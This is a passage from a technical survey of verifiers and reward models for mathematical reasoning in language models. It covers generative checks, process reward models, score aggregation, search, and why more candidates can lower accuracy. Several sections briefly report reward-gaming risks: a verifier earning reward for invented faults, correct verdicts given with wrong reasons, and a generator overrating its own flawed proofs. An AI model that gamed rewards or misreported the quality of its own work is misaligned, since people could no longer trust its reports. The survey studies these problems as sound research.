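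The paper reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises from 73% to 93.4%, but 73% is the generator's accuracy with one solution per problem, so the gain includes the benefit of choosing among several. The comparison with a discriminative verifier is more informative. The table shows accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, for verifiers trained only on grade-school problems.

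| MMLU subject | One solution | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier with written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The written checks helped more on the harder subjects. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions, about 5 instead of 32. It may not have used less computation, though, because it wrote 32 checks per solution, or about 160 in total, while the discriminative verifier scored each of its 32 solutions once.

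For two simpler tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, a program wrote error-free checks to train the verifier. The verifier then selected solutions nearly as well as a perfect one would, even for word lists longer than those it had seen in training. The quality of the checks is therefore probably a major limit on the method in mathematics.

### Filtering checks by their verdict on each step

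In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K and mark each step as correct or incorrect. They kept a check only if all its step verdicts matched PRM800K's human labels and it was at most 4,096 tokens long.

Suppose the solution is chain C, cut off after step 2, where it wrongly puts the delivery before the sale. A check that approves step 1 and rejects step 2 passes the filter. A check that rejects both steps fails, even though it correctly concludes that the solution is wrong.

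The researchers stopped at 1,000 checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the 712,000 in their copy of PRM800K. That figure excludes the labels the filter used to reject other checks.

They trained several reasoning models on these checks and called the resulting verifiers ThinkPRM. Much of the saving in labels probably comes from the starting models, which could already reason at length but did not reliably give a verdict. With prompting alone, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave no usable verdict on about half of the olympiad-level solutions. Some models repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. After training, the smallest model failed to give a verdict only about 2% of the time. The 14B model was more reliable from the start, but training still raised its score for judging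 whole solutions from 72.8 to 87.3 on OlympiadBench.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues also trained a discriminative PRM from the same 14B model on all 712,000 labels. In best-of-N selection on 100 MATH problems, ThinkPRM did as well as the discriminative PRM or better at every number of candidates. It led by 8 points on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems (about nine problems). ThinkPRM had trained only on mathematics, so these results suggest that written checking transfers better to new subjects, though the test sets are small. Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its results on MATH but made them somewhat worse outside mathematics.

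A further experiment shows the value of the step labels. The researchers built another training set by keeping every check whose final verdict matched the answer key, regardless of its verdicts on the earlier steps. This set had 128,000 checks, about twice as many as the step filter kept, but the verifier trained on it was substantially worse at guiding a step-by-step search.

ThinkPRM has two weaknesses. After a long check, the model usually assigns almost all probability to one next word, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1 and are less useful as probabilities. It is also more likely to reject a step after rejecting an earlier one.

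### Checking with code

A language model can miscalculate while checking a calculation. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that checks each step with both written reasoning and code. This PRM outperformed earlier ones on ProcessBench and improved further with more computation per verdict.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that plans its check, works through the plan over several rounds and runs Python code when needed. It checks each solution in two directions. The forward check follows the steps from the question to the answer and tests whether each one justifies the next. The backward check starts from the answer and tests whether the solution meets every condition in the question. For chain D, a backward check could start from 16 pencils and find that no step uses the delivery of 4.

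The researchers first had a language model write checks in both directions and kept those with the right verdict. They finetuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 15,000 of these checks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples. A check gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the answer key and −1 if it does not, regardless of whether its stated reasons are sound.

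The table shows accuracy when each verifier chose among the same 128 solutions per problem. Gaokao 2023 consists of questions from China's university entrance examination.

| Verifier | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, an ORM | 53.8% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, prompted only | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
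| AgentV-RL, based on Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is AgentV-RL's lead over the Skywork ORM on MATH-500. AgentV-RL beat a stronger rival, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by 8.8 points on MATH-500 but lost to it by 2.1 on GSM8K. Its lead on the AIME was two problems out of 30. The whole method added 6.6 points on MATH-500 over simply prompting the same base model. Even without the code tool, the verifier did much better than the base model, so most of the improvement does not depend on running code.

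### Grading proofs and checking the grader

To train the proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts grade proofs that a language model had written for competition problems. The verifier learns by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score $s$. For a predicted score $s'$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

with all scores equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that predicts 0.5 earns the full reward even if it has invented the fault.

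The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ into the verifier's reward removes the incentive to invent faults:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

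$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout. With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so they may overstate the improvement.

The meta-verifier also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes several analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times. If majority votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, it gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality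 checks.

Repeated checking helps because one analysis may find a fault that another misses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, the probability that at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it is $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%. But false alarms accumulate too. If each analysis has a 2% chance of reporting a fault that does not exist, a sound proof passes all 64 only 27% of the time. The proofs that completely solved competition problems passed all 64, so false alarms on them must have been rare. Repetition does not help with an error that the verifier never detects.

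### More solutions or more checks

A developer with a fixed budget must divide it between writing solutions and checking them. Suppose that a solution takes $T_s$ tokens and a check takes $T_v$. Writing $S$ solutions and checking each one $K$ times takes

$$S\,(T_s + K\,T_v)$$

tokens. If solutions and checks are equally long, one check per solution doubles the cost and 32 checks multiply it by 33. A fair test of a generative verifier would therefore compare it with majority voting over many more solutions. Comparisons with an equal number of solutions, such as those above, favour the verifier that writes the most.

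*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) derives scaling laws for dividing a compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. It finds that as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. If both grow as powers of the budget, a developer who doubles the checks per solution should generate 2.8 to 4 times as many solutions.

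Extra checks also bring diminishing returns. In a step-by-step search on MATH problems, averaging four ThinkPRM checks instead of using one raised accuracy by more than 5 points. In best-of-N selection, eight checks were hardly better than four. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues also lengthened single checks by adding prompts such as "Let me double check". For the same number of tokens, several separate checks did about as well as one longer check, or slightly better.

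More elaborate checking takes even more computation. AgentV-RL uses 8,349 tokens to check one solution in both directions, compared with 2,560 for its base model, and takes 323 seconds instead of 119. Checking 128 candidates therefore takes more than a million tokens per question. Running only the forward or only the backward check halves the computation but lowers accuracy somewhat. DeepSeekMath-V2's most intensive search begins with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem, and each round of revision produces another 512 proofs. This much computation can make sense for a hard proof but is difficult to justify for routine questions.

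### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Written checks let a person see why a verifier rejected a solution, but the stated reasons may be wrong. In one example from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly gives the total as 7.5 hours, then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The generative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.25, while a discriminative verifier gave it 0.84. The generative verifier's written check correctly identifies dividing minutes by hours as an error, but it also marks the correct total as wrong, with the explanation that the solution should have converted the minutes first.

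*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often models choose the better of two responses but write a flawed critique. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7B model trained to judge responses. A critique counted as flawed if it did not match the main points of a human critique, so the figures include trivial objections as well as false ones.

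The same work found a low rate of mismatches when models solved mathematics problems. That is little reassurance about models that check mathematics, because a yes-or-no verdict is as easy to guess as a preference. Training that rewards only the verdict, as AgentV-RL's does, therefore also rewards correct guesses supported by bad reasons.

Using another model to check a critique helps only if that model judges critiques well. Judging 49 critiques of response pairs directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 73%, GPT-5 mini on 49% and GPT-4o mini on 27%. With a human critique for comparison, they were correct on 92%, 86% and 73%. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier has the advantage that it was trained on expert ratings and judges proofs, where it is clearer what counts as a fault.

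Human critiques can also improve the verdicts. Two models that earned extra reward for matching the main points of a human critique became better at choosing the preferred response than models rewarded only for their choice.

### Models that check their own answers

A generator can act as its own verifier, which avoids training a separate model. However, Shao and colleagues found that when their proof generator wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate verifier easily found faults.

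They addressed this by rewarding accurate self-assessment. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the generator's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. If a proof deserves 0, a generator that gives it that score and describes the faults accurately earns 0.24, while one that rates it perfect earns nothing. With this training, the generator could tell its better proofs from its worse ones and improve them over several rounds.

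Without such training, self-checking can be almost useless. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two Qwen3 models look for errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems. The 4B model flagged only 12.5% of its wrong answers, and the 8B model 8.8%. At least 95% of the answers each model flagged were wrong, but so were 46% of those the 4B model accepted and 44% of those the 8B model accepted. These rates imply that about half of all the 4B model's answers were wrong, so the ones it accepted were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall.

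The set-up partly explains this result. The prompt told the models to approve a solution when in doubt and not to object to gaps in a proof, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode. A stricter prompt would probably catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Because the rejections were reliable, Xu and colleagues trained generators to avoid rejected answers but did not reward accepted ones. This worked well in programming, where tests caught most failures. On the olympiad problems, the results were similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the models rejected too few answers for the generators to learn from.

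In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether training a model to solve problems also teaches it to check solutions. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, followed by accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

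| Model | Solving, after solving practice | Solving, after checking practice | Judging, untrained | Judging, after solving practice | Judging, after checking practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to check solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. It also led to shorter solutions, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Training on solving barely improved the smallest model's checking and made the 3B model's worse. The 7B model's checking, however, improved almost as much from training on solving as from training on checking, so the gap between the two skills may be smaller in larger models.

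## From scores to a choice, and what more candidates do

A PRM gives each chain several scores, so a program needs a rule for combining them before it can compare chains. It then needs a rule for choosing among the chains or their answers. Both rules affect the result, and so does the number of candidates, because a verifier that chooses well among ten chains may choose badly among a thousand.

### Combining step scores

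Common rules take the product, the minimum or the mean of the step scores, or use only the last one. Suppose that one chain has six steps scoring 0.9 each, and another has three steps scoring 0.98, 0.98 and 0.6:

| Rule | Six steps at 0.9 | Steps at 0.98, 0.98 and 0.6 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.53 | 0.58 | Three-step chain |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Six-step chain |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.85 | Six-step chain |
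| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.83 | Six-step chain |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.60 | Six-step chain |

If the scores are conditional probabilities, as in conditional reward modelling, their product is the probability that the chain contains no error. But verifiers seldom give a sound step a score of exactly 1, so every extra step lowers the product, even a trivial one. A sound chain of 20 steps, each scored 0.97, gets only 0.54. The geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product for a chain of $n$ steps, removes this penalty for length.

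Taking the minimum step score reflects the idea that one error can invalidate an argument. The mean can be high despite such an error, since nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 average 0.90. The last score suits a verifier that predicts success from the whole prefix, because that score already depends on the earlier steps.

The choice of rule often has little effect on final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues found only a minor difference between the product and the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares the product with the last score in best-of-8 selection and finds that the averages for each of three generators differ by at most one point. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The maximum did badly, as expected, since one good step can outweigh any number of errors.

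Two rules can have similar accuracy but choose different chains. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) applied several rules to the same step scores for pools of 32 chains. With a Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean chose different chains for 121 of 500 GSM8K questions and 216 of 500 MATH-500 questions. Each rule chose a chain with the right answer for 447 of the GSM8K questions, and on MATH-500 the totals were 372 and 369. In most of the disagreements, both chosen chains had the right answer. For someone who reads the reasoning, the rule therefore matters more than the accuracy figures suggest.

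Zheng also deleted one step from a chain, had the verifier score the shortened chain, and returned it to the pool in place of another candidate. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so the chain's score rises unless the verifier scores the remaining steps lower. For all seven verifiers on both benchmarks, the deletion changed the selected chain more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was about 1 to 2 points and could be due to chance.

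### Voting with scores

Best-of-N relies entirely on the highest score, and majority voting ignores the scores. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all chains that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a^k = a)\, v_k$$

Here $a^k$ is the answer of chain $k$ and $v_k$ is its score. Suppose that ten chains for the pencil problem, whose right answer is 16, get these scores:

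| Answer | Chains | Scores | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (forgets the sale) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 16 (correct) | 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| 14 (delivery before the sale) | 6 | 0.2 each | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Best-of-N returns 28 because of one false positive, majority voting returns 14, and only the weighted vote returns 16. *SCAN* tested weighted voting with each chain's minimum or last step score as its weight, and the voting versions did better than choosing the highest-scoring chain.

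*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) describes a variant that measures each answer's quality and frequency separately. The program computes the mean score of the answer's chains and the share of chains that reach it. It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the answers, then averages them. In the example, 16 wins with 0.53, against 0.50 for each of the other answers.

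With many samples, an answer's total score becomes proportional to its frequency times its mean score. If a wrong answer appears in half the chains and the right one in a fifth, the right answer wins only if its chains score more than 2.5 times as high on average. One overrated chain can no longer decide the result, but a common wrong answer can still win if the verifier gives its chains fairly high scores.

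Voting also needs answers that a program can match. It does not apply directly to proofs, where every candidate may be worded differently.

### Searching step by step

In beam search, a program keeps a fixed number of unfinished chains, called the beam. It samples several next steps for each one, scores all the resulting prefixes, keeps the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest. This saves computation on chains that have clearly gone wrong, but the program cannot return to a prefix it has discarded.

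Suppose the beam holds two prefixes, and the verifier scores three ways to continue from "3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start". The correct step, "24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain", gets 0.80. Two wrong steps, "Before the sale the shop has 24 + 4 = 28" and "the shop sells 4, so 20 remain", get 0.85 and 0.82. The program keeps the two wrong prefixes, so every finished chain will contain an error, however accurate the verifier is on later steps. Best-of-N would have completed the correct chain, and the scores of its other steps could have made up for the small difference.

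Agrawal and colleagues point out this danger of early false positives. The risk also grows with the number of steps. If the program has an independent 5% chance of losing every correct prefix at each step, some correct prefix survives ten steps only 60% of the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even without independence, the chance that a step-by-step search fails is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step. With a 5% chance of failure at each of ten steps, the search therefore succeeds at least half the time.

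*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifier-guided search with ordinary repeated sampling. Search did better with few samples but gained less from each additional one and eventually fell behind. In one setting, repeated sampling overtook search at four samples and led by about 20% at 32. Search fell further behind on harder problems and on problems unlike the verifier's training data. It discards the variety that makes a large sample useful, and it does so based on the verifier's judgements of unfinished chains, which are its least certain.

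### The limit for a yes-or-no verifier

Some verifiers only accept or reject a chain, and a threshold turns any score into such a verdict. For one question, let $p$ be the probability that a sampled chain is correct, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A new chain is correct and passes with probability $p(1-b)$, and it is incorrect and passes with probability $(1-p)a$. The total probability of passing is therefore

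$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose the program picks at random among the chains that pass, and counts the question as failed if none does. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that its accuracy with $N$ independent chains is

$$A_N = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}\,\Big[1-(1-s)^N\Big]$$

The bracket is the probability that at least one chain passes. The fraction in front is the precision, the share of passing chains that are correct. More candidates bring the bracket closer to 1 but leave the precision unchanged, so accuracy rises towards the precision and stops there. For $p = 0.2$, the formula gives:

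| False-positive rate $a$ | False-negative rate $b$ | 1 chain | 4 chains | 16 chains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 53% | 56% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 100% |

The verifier that never rejects a correct chain does best with four chains. With 16, the best verifier is the one that never accepts an incorrect chain, even though it rejects half of the correct ones. False positives therefore matter more as the number of chains grows.

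False negatives also lower the limit unless there are no false positives at all. Agrawal and colleagues' theorem for PRISM says that false negatives only slow convergence, but it assumes $a = 0$. Dividing the precision's numerator and denominator by $p(1-b)$ shows the general case:

$$\text{limit} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p}\cdot\dfrac{a}{1-b}}$$

The verifier affects the limit only through $a/(1-b)$, so rejecting half of the correct chains does as much damage as accepting twice as many incorrect ones. On the steps in PRMBench, PRISM reduced $a$ from 69.3% to 47.1% but also raised $b$, so the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.54, a smaller improvement than the fall in $a$ alone suggests. A stricter threshold can also lower the ratio if it removes a larger share of the incorrect chains than of the correct ones. But fewer chains then pass, so the program needs more candidates.

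Calling the verifier repeatedly can help if its mistakes are independent. If a judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent calls would be right about 98% of the time. But real mistakes tend to repeat. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

With such correlated mistakes, a vote among judges can even lower precision. Suppose a judge accepts each correct chain with probability 0.9 per call. It accepts a convincing quarter of the incorrect chains with probability 0.8 and never accepts the rest. Taking the majority of three calls raises the acceptance rate for correct chains from 90% to 97.2%, a factor of 1.08. The rate for incorrect chains rises from 20% to 22.4%, a factor of 1.12, so precision falls slightly. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the limit exactly when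 false acceptances grow by the larger factor, and found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Why late acceptances deserve less trust

The same verifier can be reliable on easy questions but unreliable on hard ones. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, a passing chain is correct 98% of the time if $p = 0.8$, but only 9% of the time if $p = 0.01$. On the hard question, incorrect chains are so common that the tenth of them that pass far outnumber the correct ones.

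A program that samples until a chain passes therefore gives less reliable answers the more chains it has to sample. Suppose that half of the questions have $p = 0.8$ and half have $p = 0.01$. Of the chains that pass on the first attempt, 87% are correct, compared with 62% on the second, 30% on the third and 9% on the tenth. The verifier has not changed, but by the tenth attempt nearly all the unanswered questions are hard ones.

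In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this effect in programming. They accepted a program if it passed the HumanEval benchmark's limited tests, then checked it against the much larger HumanEval+ test suite. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts. Weaker generators also produced more false positives. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because too few of their accepted programs were correct.

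The researchers then gave each accepted program a reward of 1 if it was correct and a penalty of $c$ if it was not. Accepting an answer with precision $q$ is worthwhile only if $q > c(1-q)$, or

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For $c = 4$ the precision must exceed 80%, which the verifier with a limit of 71% could never reach. In the experiment, the best number of attempts at this penalty was five or fewer for all four generators tested, even when computation was free. With a larger penalty, the best number can be zero. The false-positive rate rose much more gradually for some generators, such as the Code Llama models, than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

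Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a generator needed to get its first solution past an automatic verifier, by which point at least one other had failed. Human experts and two language models then judged a sample of the accepted solutions. The table shows the share that each judged false positives.

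| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The experts judged almost half of the solutions accepted after five to eight attempts to be wrong. Both language models' judgements showed the same trend but missed at least half of the false positives in most groups, so a developer who audits accepted solutions with another model may greatly underestimate how many are wrong. Rao and colleagues were collecting solutions to train on. In that setting, extra sampling mainly adds solutions to hard problems, and those solutions are the most likely to be wrong.

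### Graded scores and the normal model

Most verifiers give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score. So whether more candidates help depends on how quality relates to score at the top of the score range.

The simplest model assumes that each chain has a quality $G$ and a score $P$, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$. In that case,

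$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is normally distributed noise, independent of the score. Choosing the highest score tells the program nothing about $Z$, whose average stays at zero. The average quality of the chosen chain is therefore $r$ times the average highest score, as Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove. A perfect verifier has $r = 1$, so an imperfect one gets exactly the fraction $r$ of its gain:

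| Candidates | Gain with a perfect verifier | Gain with $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of quality. For any positive $r$, they keep growing as candidates are added, but ever more slowly. An imperfect verifier needs many more candidates for the same gain. At $r = 0.5$, it needs about 31 to match a perfect verifier with four. When the perfect verifier has a very large number of candidates, $N$, the number needed to match it approaches $N^{1/r^2}$, or $N^4$ at $r = 0.5$. This formula gives 256 for $N = 4$, so it overstates the number needed at practical sizes.

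Real verifiers can do much better or much worse than their overall correlation predicts. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests on computer-generated programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32% of a perfect verifier's value at 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% of a perfect verifier's value at 32 candidates, because they ranked the best candidates well even though they fit the rest poorly.

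### When more candidates lower accuracy

For accuracy to peak and then decline, chains with the very highest scores must be worse than chains that score a little lower. The normal model rules this out, since in it a higher score is always better evidence. Suppose instead that a verifier's scores for one question fall into three groups:

| Score | Share of chains | Correct within the group |
|---|---|---|
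| 0.2 | 80% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% |

This verifier is useful on the whole, because the middle group is far better than the bottom one. Its flaw affects one chain in a hundred. Iyengar gives a formula for this case. If $R_j$ is the share of chains in group $j$ or lower, and $\eta_j$ is the share of correct chains within the group, best-of-N accuracy is

$$P_N = \sum_j \big(R_j^N - R_{j-1}^N\big)\,\eta_j$$

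The difference in brackets is the probability that the highest score among $N$ chains falls in group $j$. The results are:

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 15 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 42% | 59% | 32% | 10% |

With few candidates, best-of-N mostly shifts the choice from the bottom group to the middle one. As the number grows, the candidates almost always include a chain from the top group, which is then selected. At 1,000 candidates, the program does worse than it would with a single chain and no verifier.

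Cobbe and colleagues' accuracy peaked at 400 candidates, but the decline can begin much earlier. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports results for a standard PRM choosing among chains from a MetaMath generator. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 128 lowered its accuracy from 43.6% to 29.5% on GSM-Plus and from 21.2% to 17.2% on MATH-500. When the PRM also scored the steps in reverse order, accuracy on GSM-Plus fell much less, from 47.5% to 44.6%.

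Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the decline using short programs, whose true quality they could measure exactly by running them on test inputs. Their learned verifier scored programs using only which symbols they contained, in what pairs, and how long they were. The true score of its choices peaked near 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, barely above the 0.08 of a random program. When programs were selected by running them, the true score rose steadily to 0.83. In a second test with a much larger space of possible programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of declining, so the decline is not inevitable.

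Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a verifier with a small average error can still fail this way. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error over chains from the generator, and let $C$ measure how much more often an ideal generator would write the good chains than the actual one does. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $N$ is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most roughly

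$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

As the sample grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good chain, and the second grows because it is also more likely to contain one that the verifier scores far too high. For example, suppose the verifier is exact except on one kind of wrong chain, which the generator produces once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier scores 1 instead of 0. The mean squared error is 0.001, but a set of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of including such a chain.

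The bound alone does not prove that accuracy must fall, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall grows with $N$. In their experiments on GSM8K with the reward model OASST, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased. In practice, nobody knows $C$ or the error $\varepsilon$ for a new question, but the best $N$ for the bound grows roughly as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ to an eighth allows about four times as many candidates.

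They propose replacing the highest-score rule with a cautious random choice. The probability of choosing a chain is proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff $\lambda$, and chains below the cutoff have no chance. The method sets $\lambda$ so that the weights

$$w = \max\Big(0, \frac{\hat r - \lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

average 1 over the candidates, where $\hat r$ is the verifier's score and $\beta$ controls the caution. A rare chain can then become only a limited number of times more likely than it was under the generator, whatever the sample size.

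In the three-group example with $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.183 and the weights are 0.17, 4.17 and 7.17. The overrated top group's share of the choices rises about sevenfold, but only from 1% to 7%. Accuracy with a large sample is 57%, slightly below the 59% of best-of-15 and far above the 10% of best-of-1,000. The theory guarantees that more sampling cannot push the result below a certain level, but that level depends on $\beta$, which a developer still has to tune.

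A developer can also estimate the best settings from data. Iyengar's method SPLIT fits the formulas to a small set of labelled questions, then uses them to set how many chains to sample, from which generators, and how often to check them. On new questions from the same benchmarks, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

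### Verifiers compared with majority voting

Voting and verification fail on different questions. If the right answer appears in 20% of the chains and the most common wrong answer in 30%, voting over many chains always picks the wrong answer, while a verifier with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$ is right 71% of the time. If the right answer appears in 60% of the chains, voting is always right, while the verifier is right 94% of the time because it sometimes picks a false positive.

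Korman (2026) found this pattern in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, using a verifier based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The verifier reads the question and the proposed answer, then scores the chain by how probable it is given both. Its training included a max-margin loss between chains with right and wrong answers. The table covers questions whose 32 chains included both right and wrong answers. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target.

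| Questions | Number | Verifier | Majority voting | Random chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right answers in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, right answers in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

Voting can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong, if the wrong samples are spread across different answers. On GSM8K, the verifier got about 27 more questions right than voting when correct samples were in the minority, and about 23 fewer when they were in the majority. The overall difference, 76.5% for the verifier against 75.4% for voting, is within the range of chance. The verifier's large gain on Countdown is less useful than it looks, because a simple program can check the arithmetic expressions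 given as answers exactly.

A verifier can also reduce the number of chains sampled, because sampling can stop as soon as one chain scores above a threshold, whereas a vote needs several chains to be informative. On Countdown, stopping this way after an average of about two chains gave 76.7%, more than voting achieved with all 32.

Combining the methods can give the benefits of both. In the example where the right answer has 20% of the chains and a wrong one has 30%, the right answer wins a vote among accepted chains by 20% to 3%. This works only if the verifier's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. If it accepts 70% of the chains with the common wrong answer, that answer wins by 21% to 20%.

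Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a more elaborate selector, in which critics first reject some candidates and the rest then compete in pairs. They report that it closed 85% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice on the harder MATH problems and 77% on GSM-Plus, beating majority voting by a wide margin on both. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, one attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks, at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0%, and the selector reached 76.4%.

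Giving the selector more of the surrounding code raised the share of the gap it closed from 24% to 40% on a fixed set of attempts by another model. When the selector's comparisons were systematically misleading, selection made the results worse.

### Selecting an answer or solving the question

A capable verifier may beat majority voting by working out its own answer and picking the candidate that matches, rather than by judging the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two abilities by testing each verifier with and without the candidates. The tests used multiple-choice questions about videos, so the results may not carry over to mathematics.

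On the Video-Holmes benchmark, the generator produced eight chains for each of 1,837 questions. A randomly chosen chain was right 55.6% of the time, and majority voting was right 58.9% of the time.

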